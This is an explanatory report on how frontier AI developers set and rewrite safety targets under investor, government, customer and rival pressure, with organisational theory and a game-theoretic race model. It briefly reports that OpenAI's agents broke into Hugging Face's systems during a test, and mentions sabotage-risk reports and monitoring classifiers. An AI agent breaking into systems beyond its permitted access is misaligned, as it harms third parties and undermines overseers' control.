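# How AI developers set safety targets under investor, government and customer pressure

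## What is a safety target, and who sets it?

A safety target is a stated safety aim, limit or condition that an AI developer sets for its own work. A company might promise to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, or to keep a model off the market until certain protections work. Developers began publishing such promises as voluntary policies in 2023, and laws in California and the European Union now address some of the same issues.

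The highest-stakes safety targets belong to frontier AI developers, companies that train general-purpose models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published the most about their targets. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are also frontier developers.

A frontier developer depends on four things that other people control. It needs capital to train a model long before the model earns anything. It needs computing power from data centres full of specialised chips, which it often rents from cloud companies that also own part of the developer. It needs formal or tacit permission to operate from governments, which can fine it or restrict what it sells. And it needs paying customers. Anyone who supplies one of these can ask for something in return, such as a stricter or looser safety target, and may even share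 in the decision. In an update for the UK AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with Microsoft, its main investor and cloud supplier at the time. The board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability.

### Five kinds of target

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry when it can meaningfully help a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with what a novice could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so a model can still reach High even if other chatbots already give the same help. A model reaches Critical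 when its abilities open a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A threshold on its own only sorts models, so developers attach required safeguards to it. OpenAI requires a model rated High in biology to have security controls against theft and protections against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. One such protection is restricting access. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Cyber to find software vulnerabilities and test how attackers could use them. When the company released the model on 5 November 2026, only a few customers it had vetted could use it, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

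Some targets state the conditions for delaying or withholding a model. OpenAI's 2025 rule for Critical models was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This rule applied during training, even if the company never planned to sell the model.

Other targets commit a share of resources. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. This second figure is not a target, because OpenAI never promised to use that much computing on monitoring and could use less if monitoring became more efficient.

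Finally, there are limits on what customers may do with a model. OpenAI, for example, bans the use of its products to manipulate political views. Until 2025, its Preparedness Framework treated persuasion as a risk to measure in the model. That year OpenAI revised the framework to handle persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. The change matters because a threshold triggers an internal review before a model is released, while a use limit mostly applies to customers afterwards.

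Developers set out many of these targets in a safety framework, a published document that covers the company's targets for severe risks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, identified twelve companies with such a framework. They include all five developers named above, as well as Microsoft, Amazon and the chip maker NVIDIA. METR found that the frameworks' common elements include capability thresholds, protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run it) and restrictions on deployment. Developers tend to put pledges of resources and most use limits elsewhere, in announcements, usage policies and contracts.

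Even within one framework, some statements are firmer than others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals, but Anthropic calls the goals themselves "not hard commitments" but public aims against which it will grade itself. It adds that it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal just because it could not reach it. OpenAI made a similar reservation in September 2026 about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. It called them an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Counting every such statement as a promise would overstate how many promises a developer has broken.

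### From draft to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a useful example because the company has published both the procedure and a case in which it was used. A model with tools meets the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

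Specialists draft the targets. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 made the Preparedness team responsible for the technical work and for maintaining the framework. The team researches and forecasts risks, runs tests, and sends regular reports with recommended changes to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI (2025) describes this group as a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigations and makes recommendations to leadership. Under the 2025 framework, the group also approves the threat models, which describe in detail how a capability could lead to severe harm and from which the thresholds are derived.

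Staff run automated tests on each new model, with scores set in advance to indicate that it may have crossed a threshold. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the advisory group, which considers both the scores and the quality of the tests. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, for instance by outside experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists how harm could occur, the protection against each type of harm, the evidence that the protections work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, request more testing, or find the protections inadequate and propose better ones or a narrower release.

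OpenAI's Leadership, defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, accepts or refuses the remaining risk and makes the "go/no-go" call. It can decide without the advisory group, which under the framework has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members of the group that advises it, for one-year terms, and the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. OpenAI undertakes to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with some limits for sensitive information. A chief executive would therefore find it hard to override the group's advice without people in the company noticing.

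The board and, in particular, its Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, sit above the chief executive. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, while the framework's wording gives the board the power to reverse a decision or impose a different course. The procedure does not require Leadership to wait for either body before releasing a model, so the board's check is a power to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI is vague about who conducts these reviews, saying that determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

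Changes to the text go through the same process. The advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and Leadership decides, though the board can reverse the decision. The person the threshold is supposed to restrain can therefore also change it. OpenAI has a separate procedure for its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The legal department runs that procedure, material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight, and the company must publish its reasons within 30 days.

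At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether to go ahead. The chief executive then informs the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the ordinary shareholders that has a say in choosing directors. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models already impose much of the risk, the board and the trust must both approve in advance. The board must also approve changes to Anthropic's policy, in consultation with the trust.

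OpenAI's Critical threshold was nearly three years old when a model reached it, but the company worked out much of what the threshold required when it already had the model. In August 2026, after several days of tests on an unreleased model, Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release, which began two days later. The 2025 framework had set out detailed security controls only for the High level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting it in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness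 Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### Origin and binding force

A safety target can come from the developer's own priorities, from the demands of investors, governments or customers, or from a rival's example. It binds if it changes what the developer does when keeping it requires a sacrifice. Organisational theorists draw a related distinction between official goals, which an organisation states, and operative goals, which its budgets and decisions show. A target's origin does not settle whether it binds, because a developer may abandon a target it chose freely or keep one that others imposed.

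A developer may keep or ignore a safety target it sets for itself. The founders of Larkfield, an invented developer, set two targets before any customer or regulator raised the matter. The first is that an outside laboratory must test whether each model gives help with pathogens. When the laboratory runs six weeks late and a rival launches first, Larkfield still waits for the results and loses a contract. The second is to give a tenth of the company's computing power to safety research. Larkfield moves the safety team's jobs to the back of the queue whenever a product launch runs short of chips, although the promise remains on its website.

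Larkfield then sells to a hospital group, which insists that its own doctors approve every model update before it reaches the wards. Larkfield had never considered such a rule, but this outside demand binds it. When an update that would halve its computing bill fails the doctors' review, Larkfield keeps running the older model. At an international summit, a minister asks developers to name the capability level at which they would stop, and Larkfield names one. A year later a model scores above it. The managers decide that the test measured the wrong thing, raise the level and release on schedule, so this outside demand does not bind the company. They may be right about the test, which is partly why such cases are hard to judge from outside the company.

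A safety target is genuine if it constrains what the developer does, whoever first asked for it, and nominal if the developer would drop or weaken it when it became costly. Some writers also require that the developer would keep the target after the outside demand ended. By that standard, the hospital rule is genuine only if Larkfield would keep it after the contract ran out.

The history of a real target is seldom simple. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. A year later, outside demand brought the subject back, as harmful manipulation, in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote partly to satisfy the EU's code of practice. But OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, relies mainly on monitoring after release, and sets no graded levels like those it uses for cyberattacks,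 so it is not yet clear what the target would require the company to do.

The origin of OpenAI's safety target for Astra is clearer than how strongly it bound the company. OpenAI wrote the first version of its framework in 2023, before the California and EU rules that it now has to meet. Keeping to the framework in 2026 held up work. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the workloads met the new requirements. But in July, a few weeks before the Astra results, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Help Net Security gives both the break-in and the Astra results as the background to OpenAI's two-week pause in part of its training.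 OpenAI has said that its tighter measures were not solely a response to the break-in. The episode doesn't show how long OpenAI would have paused for the threshold alone, if no company had been harmed and there had been no public attention.

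## How do outside parties come to shape an organisation's goals?

OpenAI's pause over Astra involved both the company's own rule and outside pressure. Sociologists studied similar cases in hospitals, factories and government agencies decades before frontier AI models existed. They disagree about where outsiders' influence comes from and how far it reaches into an organisation. A more recent mathematical model of rival AI teams shows how competitors could lower a developer's safety without demanding anything.

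### Official and operative goals

In 1961 the sociologist Charles Perrow complained that few researchers had looked closely at what organisations were trying to do. To help them, he distinguished official goals from operative goals, the ones an organisation pursues in practice. An official goal, such as a general purpose stated in a charter or annual report, leaves open how the organisation will pursue it and which goal gives way when two conflict. For example, a developer may say that it exists to make AI both safe and widely useful. Outsiders learn which comes first when a safety test runs late and managers have to decide whether to launch.

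Kerr (1975) quoted Perrow's remark that official goals are "purposely vague and general". Hardly anyone objects to the official goal that all Americans are entitled to health care, for example, but fewer people accept an operative goal, because it specifies where the money will come from. Safety targets can be read in the same way. Nobody at a developer has a reason to oppose a promise to take safety seriously, but OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power, if kept, would have taken chips away from other teams.

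Perrow also argued that operative goals come to reflect the concerns of the people who can handle the organisation's most difficult task, because those people gain power. Every organisation has to raise capital, win acceptance for what it does, find skilled people and coordinate their work. Its technology and stage of growth determine which of these is hardest at a given time. His main example was the non-profit general hospital, where trustees held the most power while donations were the main problem, and doctors gained it as medical skill became more important. By the same reasoning, the executives who raise money should have the most influence at an AI developer that is running short of it, and lawyers and safety staff should gain influence when the company's right to operate is in doubt.

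### Competition, bargaining, co-optation and coalition

Three years before Perrow, James Thompson and William McEwen argued that setting goals is a recurring problem for an organisation, because it can only pursue what society, or some part of it, "wants done or can be persuaded to support". Researchers had tended to treat an organisation's goals as a fixed standard for judging its performance. Thompson and McEwen accepted that goals may come about by blunder and that outside events may defeat the most careful plan. They described four ways an organisation deals with outsiders, which differ in how directly the outsiders take part in its decisions.

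Competition is rivalry between organisations for the support of a third party, such as a customer, who can choose between them. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for businesses that could use either ChatGPT or Claude. The threat of losing a sale may be enough to make an organisation change, even if the customer doesn't ask it to. Competition can also change an organisation's rules by changing who runs it. Tolbert and Hall describe Alvin Gouldner's 1954 study of a gypsum company, in which pressure from competitors helped bring in new leaders, who changed how the company used rules and supervised its workers.

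Bargaining means negotiating an exchange in which each side accepts some limit on its own plans to get what the other has. For example, Microsoft gave OpenAI money and cloud computing in return for rights to use OpenAI's models.

Co-optation means bringing outsiders into the leadership to head off a threat to the organisation. In 2024 OpenAI gave a board seat to Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency. This was co-optation if the company hoped to ease official worries about its security. Outsiders who join the leadership can also change the organisation's aims. Tolbert and Hall cite Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American federal development agency. The agency tried to give local people a democratic voice in its decisions, but the wealthier farmers ended up steering it.

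In a coalition, organisations commit to deciding together for a common purpose, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with their Deployment Safety Board. It may be unclear whose target a joint board enforces. In a bargain, by contrast, an observer who can read the contract can often see which side asked for a given term.

### Resource dependence

A small customer and the owner of a scarce data centre can both bargain with a developer, but they are unlikely to get equally good terms. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, explained the difference by what the organisation needs and who controls it, an approach known as resource dependence. As the education scholar Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, sets out their argument, an organisation depends heavily on an outsider under three conditions:

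- The resource is important. It makes up a large share of what the organisation buys or sells, or the organisation could not carry on without it.
- The outsider has discretion over it. Every firm needs electricity, but the electric company gains little influence from this because it cannot simply refuse to sell.
- The organisation has few alternatives.

All three conditions hold when a developer rents nearly all its computing power from one cloud company, the cloud company can set its own terms, and no one else has enough chips to spare. None of them holds for a single chatbot subscriber. A government that can ban a product from its territory is a less clear case. No one else can allow the product there, but the government's discretion depends on the law, and the importance of its permission depends on how much the developer sells there.

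Pfeffer and Salancik built on the sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 proposal that B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. Dependence usually runs both ways, so the party that depends less has the advantage. A cloud company that has invested billions in a developer, and counts on the developer's business to fill its data centres, has a good deal to lose from a quarrel. Emerson described four ways for the weaker party to narrow the gap. It can care less about what the stronger party supplies, find another source, make the stronger party care more about what it gets in return, or combine with others so that the stronger party has no alternative. Proposals for common safety limits rely on the last of these, since a customer who dislikes one developer's limits gains nothing by moving to a rival with the same limits. Thompson later added another option, according to *The Propositions of James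 D. Thompson*. Organisations try to take over any activity that would leave them exposed if outsiders controlled it, as a developer does when it builds its own data centres.

Emerson used the term "cost reduction" for a change in the weaker party's values that makes a stronger party's demands less painful to meet, without changing the imbalance of power. A developer's staff might come to believe in a safety rule that a customer forced on them, and keep it after the customer left. They might also come to believe that a limit they dropped under pressure had always been a mistake. Sincere belief in a target is therefore weak evidence that the developer thought of it first.

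Outsiders also influence an organisation's goals through people inside it. *Organizational goals*, a review of the research, describes Richard Cyert and James March's view of the firm as a coalition of shareholders, managers, employees and others, who settle its goals by continual bargaining. Pfeffer and Salancik argue that the insiders who secure what the firm most needs have more influence in that bargaining. An investor may not have to mention safety if the executive who deals with investors already argues for an earlier release. More broadly, Scott and Davis argue that observers give leaders too much credit, since much of what organisations do is a response to other organisations. This caution is relevant to AI developers, whose founders are well known.

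The book's evidence includes a study in which researchers asked Israeli managers how much profit they would give up to invest in an area the government wanted to develop. Managers whose firms depended more on the government were willing to give up more. The investment was hypothetical, however, so the managers may have been more generous than they would have been with real money.

In *More than a Metaphor*, Wry and colleagues (2013) addressed the complaint, which they trace to Pfeffer himself, that resource dependence theory had become little more than an "appealing metaphor". This is a real danger when the theory is applied to AI, because once a developer has given in to an outside party, it is easy to find something the developer needed from that party. The theory explains the outcome only if an observer can judge the dependence beforehand, for instance from the share of computing power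 one supplier provides or the time it would take to replace that supplier.

### Decoupling

An outsider with a lot of leverage may still get only a document. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and programmes because society sees them as signs of a properly run organisation. These bring legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve the work. In one of the paper's examples, a firm needs safety rules and a safety department to avoid charges of negligence, and its no-smoking signs serve that purpose "regardless of their enforcement".

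A general rule may suit a particular case badly, conflict with another rule, or cost more to follow than the firm wants to pay. The firm could refuse the rule, but it would lose support. It could admit that the rule doesn't fit, or promise to reform, but either would concede that its present arrangements are unsound. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations usually keep the policy but let staff work as practical needs require, which they called decoupling. Managers leave the details to professionals, set goals too vague for anyone to show they were missed, and collect little data on results. Hospitals, in their example, report on treating patients rather than on curing them. Managers also keep inspection to a minimum, because it might reveal the gap between policy and practice.

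Outsiders often help keep the gap between an organisation's formal structure and its actual work out of sight. Accrediting agencies, boards and governments tend to accept an organisation's credentials at face value, since checking them would be laborious and might embarrass everyone. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, because employees mostly act in good faith and work hard to keep things running smoothly. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether this decoupling leaves society worse off.

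They expected decoupling where results are hard to appraise, and gave schools and research and development units as examples. A customer can compare two frontier models' programming skills in an afternoon, but nobody can easily measure how far a developer's safeguard has lowered the chance of a rare disaster. The theory therefore suggests that a developer's product goals will stay close to its daily work, while its safety policies may drift away from it.

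Meyer and Rowan also noticed that powerful organisations help to write the rules they later obey. Car makers, for instance, try to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car. Similarly, if an AI developer publishes a safety policy and a legislature copies it into law, the developer's own target becomes an outside demand as well.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, divided decoupling into two kinds. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. For example, a developer promises to test every model for help with biological weapons, then skips the test in a busy month. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. For example, a developer runs the test every time, but the public is no safer because the questions cover textbook knowledge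 and reveal little about whether a novice could make a pathogen.

Bromley and Powell argued that demands for accountability and transparency press organisations to bring their practice into line with their policies. An organisation can satisfy those demands with a policy that doesn't achieve its purpose, so more disclosure may leave this problem, called means–ends decoupling, as the larger one. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly argues that researchers of corporate social responsibility need to study what a company's activities do for society and the environment as well as whether the company carries them out. An auditor with a checklist can find a skipped safety test, but only someone who understands the danger can recognise a useless one. A useless test can still be a binding target, because the developer may delay a release and lose money while waiting for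 the results.

### A race between developers

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used game theory to model how competition affects safety. They looked for the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

In this model, n teams compete to be the first to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, but when it is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

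Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its progress score is its capability c minus s, so each unit of safety reduces its progress by one unit. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

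In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are then in identical positions, so all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth es to it, so it gains ε × es/µ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

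s = µ/(en).

A team does better by cutting safety if it is above this level and by adding safety if it is below. If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety.

In an example with e = 1 and µ = 1, five teams all start at complete safety. Winning is worth 1, so a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 gains 0.01 by raising its chance of winning by that amount. It loses only a fifth of 0.01, or 0.002, from the extra risk, so it benefits from the cut, as do the other four teams. As everyone's safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to end in disaster. At s = 0.2, a further cut gains 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, which equals the loss from the extra risk, so the teams stop there, with an 80% probability of disaster.

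All five teams would have done better to keep the complete safety they started with, when each could expect a payoff of 0.2 (a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 1). In equilibrium, each expects 0.04. No team can fix this alone, because restoring its own safety would mostly help a less careful rival win.

The risk of disaster depends a good deal on the settings. With e = 1 and µ = 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Lowering e to 0.5 reduces it to 60% for five teams and to zero for two, which choose complete safety. If each team learns its own capability, the risk with e = 1 and µ = 1 rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, so the risk is higher when the race is close. This is awkward for developers that publish the results of capability tests, although Armstrong and colleagues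 concede that secrecy can also undermine the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

The argument that a race leads developers to skimp on safety depends heavily on the assumption that safety work always slows them down. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader questioned this assumption, suggesting that teams may have to make an AI safe in some respects for it to be effective in the real world. The reader offered no alternative model of the race, but the objection is a good one. Work that makes an AI model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, so developers in a race have no reason to skimp on it. The assumption fits much better with securing the model's weights against theft or waiting a month for a test result.

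The prize in the model also goes entirely to one team. In today's market several developers sell comparable models, and a company that launches second still has customers, which weakens the temptation to cut safety. The model also has no investors, customers or government, and the same reader proposed adding a regulator. A regulator that fined careless teams would make each cut in safety less attractive, while an investor who insisted on finishing first would have the opposite effect. Armstrong and colleagues suggested refinements such as levels of enmity that vary between teams and a race that unfolds over time. Nobody has measured e or µ for real developers, so the 80% figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

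### What each theory predicts

If Perrow is right, a developer's official safety goals can stay the same for years while its operative goals change, and the change will show in budgets, staffing and release dates. A developer that kept giving its safety team the promised computing power during a chip shortage would show that its official goal was also an operative one. On Thompson and McEwen's account, targets should change when the developer's relationships with outside parties change, for example after a new contract, the arrival of an outside director or the end of a joint board. Targets that stayed the same through many such changes would count against that account.

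Resource dependence theory predicts more specifically that a developer should agree to a request from a party it cannot replace but refuse the same request from one it can. A party's influence should also fade once the developer finds another supplier or source of income. It would be evidence against the theory if a developer refused its most important customer or investor and accepted the loss, or if it gave in to a party that had nothing it needed.

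If safety policies are decoupled from practice, we would expect developers' published frameworks to grow more alike while their daily practices continue to differ, and we would expect the companies to resist close inspection. It would be evidence against this kind of decoupling if a company invited in an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access as an employee, who was free to publish bad news. In means–ends decoupling, companies would complete their tests on time and keep their reports in order, but still have a kind of accident that the tests were meant to prevent.

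The race model predicts that a developer will reduce safety as rivals catch up and restore it as the developer pulls ahead, even if no customer or investor has asked for a change. On this model, we would also expect competitor clauses, which tie a developer's duties to what its rivals do. However, a weaker target after a rival's launch is poor evidence for the race model over resource dependence, because the launch also gives customers another supplier. The two theories differ when a developer has a comfortable lead and a powerful customer asks for fewer safeguards, because only resource dependence gives the developer a reason to agree. Neither theory would easily explain why a developer kept a safeguard that put it at a disadvantage while a rival was close behind and no one it depended on was asking for that safeguard.

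## Why have developers rewritten their promises to hold back?

In a September 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models whenever its protections fell behind the models' abilities. It has revised the policy eight times, and since February 2026 its duty to delay has depended on what rival developers do. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself a narrower right to respond to rivals. Anthropic gives competition as the main reason for its largest revision, but it also made several changes just as a model was approaching the limit being changed.

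### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, a scale modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level set out the protections Anthropic thought a model needed, given how dangerous it was. If the company was about to train a model that needed stronger protections than were in place, it was supposed to pause training or delay release until those protections were ready. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

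Anthropic's promise always had an exception for what others might do. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have had to consult governments before invoking it. In October 2024 a footnote made the exception much wider. Anthropic might now lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This competitor clause came 16 months before the rewrite that drew attention to the subject.

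The October 2024 version also changed how Anthropic would determine when it had to stop. The 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance, which the company ran at least every three months and designed to leave a wide margin before the danger point. Anthropic replaced these with a general duty to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold. It extended the interval to six months and gave up the fixed margin, because it couldn't yet predict how quickly abilities would grow. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help no longer automatically required stronger protections, but it did lead to more testing and faster work on them.

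Some of these changes followed from Anthropic's review of the policy's first year, which found several small breaches. The company had finished its latest evaluations three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and run tests in one domain that were not designed to establish the required margin. It judged that these breaches had created little risk, but concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. There is a good case for a longer interval, since a rushed test can make a model look safer than it is, but a three-day delay is weak evidence that staff needed another three months.

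In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat steps. This left Anthropic freer to wait until a more dangerous kind of model was close before writing the rules for it.

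The next revision, on 14 May 2025, was a single footnote that narrowed the security against theft of model weights required under ASL-3, one of Anthropic's levels of protection. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to that danger. Eight days after the revision, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic's account of the danger is plausible, but an outsider can't tell whether it would have narrowed the standard if it had already been able to meet the old one.

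### The February 2026 rewrite

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model would cross by fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic would then have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and rested on more subjective judgements than it would have liked. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

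Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company explained there that the old policy had committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. For each capability threshold, the new version lists what Anthropic plans to do by itself and what every frontier developer should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

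For some dangers, Anthropic's own promises are close to what it recommends for the whole industry. Where a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. These include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and answers, and rewards for outsiders who find ways round them. Anthropic expects these measures to meet its industry recommendation too, but gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

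The lists differ much more for AI that can replace or dramatically speed up large teams of researchers. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model show that even hackers backed by the most powerful states are unlikely to steal or misuse it. This would probably require roughly Security Level 4, a standard from the think tank RAND that is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. The developer should also be able to stop its own employees, including the chief executive, from misusing the model. For itself, Anthropic promises to pursue ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour, test Claude's conduct systematically, and publish findings. The company could complete all of these substantial projects and still fall short of what it tells the industry is necessary.

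Under the old policy, Anthropic also had to stop if a required safeguard was missing. Under the new one, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that estimates the danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, it can count the risk that rivals would create anyway as a reason to go ahead. It must then describe how its models and protections compare with theirs and what it has done to persuade governments to act. Readers may learn more about Anthropic's reasoning from these reports than they would have under the old policy, but the company now has to explain its judgement instead of meeting a condition.

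Anthropic gave a technical reason for rewriting its promises as well as a competitive one. It could not yet say in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a future threshold, or which protections would then be enough. Lists of required controls had proved too rigid, so it preferred to ask whether a developer could make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic acknowledged that developers may disagree about what counts as a strong argument. It thought the best solution was for an outside body to judge all frontier developers' arguments, ideally under national regulation.

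### When rivals' conduct still requires a delay

An appendix to the new policy keeps a duty to delay in two situations. The duty applies only to a "highly capable" model, which in February 2026 meant one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

In one situation, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the other situation, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then delay until it at least matches these competitors' overall risk reduction. The appendix also promises that Anthropic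 will make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard if this would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor, but Anthropic would not necessarily delay to do so.

Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model while three rivals are two months behind. Two of them have excellent safeguards and the third has hardly any. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it doesn't have a clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. If the third rival leaves the market, Anthropic has to match the other two companies' safeguards. If all three rivals fall a year behind, Anthropic has to delay until it can show that the risk is contained or until they have nearly caught up, which a long delay would allow them to do.

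The lead condition is close to what the race model would predict, since a developer with a large lead risks less by being cautious. But several companies now release comparable models within months of each other. Anthropic promises nothing about delay if the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which may be the most likely case.

Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic had to meet its own requirements unless it could point to a reckless competitor. Under the 2026 appendix, it has no duty to delay unless it has clear evidence about its competitors, so uncertainty now favours going ahead, where it used to favour holding back. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and that it will have to use its judgement. Rivals keep their unreleased models and security arrangements secret, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence.

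Readers pointed out that the February text could be taken to mean that Anthropic would pause only where the appendix required it. In April the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix didn't require it. Anthropic presented this as a clarification, which seems right, because a company doesn't need a policy to allow it to pause. The addition gives outsiders some idea of the company's intentions, but no commitment they could later accuse it of breaking.

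### The argument over promising alone

Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that one developer pausing while others continue could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped training for six months because its protections against theft weren't ready, its customers could move to a rival whose model is equally capable but less well protected. The careful developer would lose income that paid for safety research, access to the newest models for that research, and some of its influence with lawmakers. Dangerous models would still reach the public at about the same time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February 2026 that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were rushing ahead.

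A promise to stop can also bias the measurements that trigger it. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would halt the company's main business, everyone involved has a reason to find that the model is just below it. A company that must publish its findings but doesn't have to stop may find it easier to be honest. Anthropic hoped that public goals for safety work would still push its teams to finish hard projects that conflict with commercial priorities. It says the deadlines in its earlier policy had this effect, forcing the company to build protections it might otherwise have put off.

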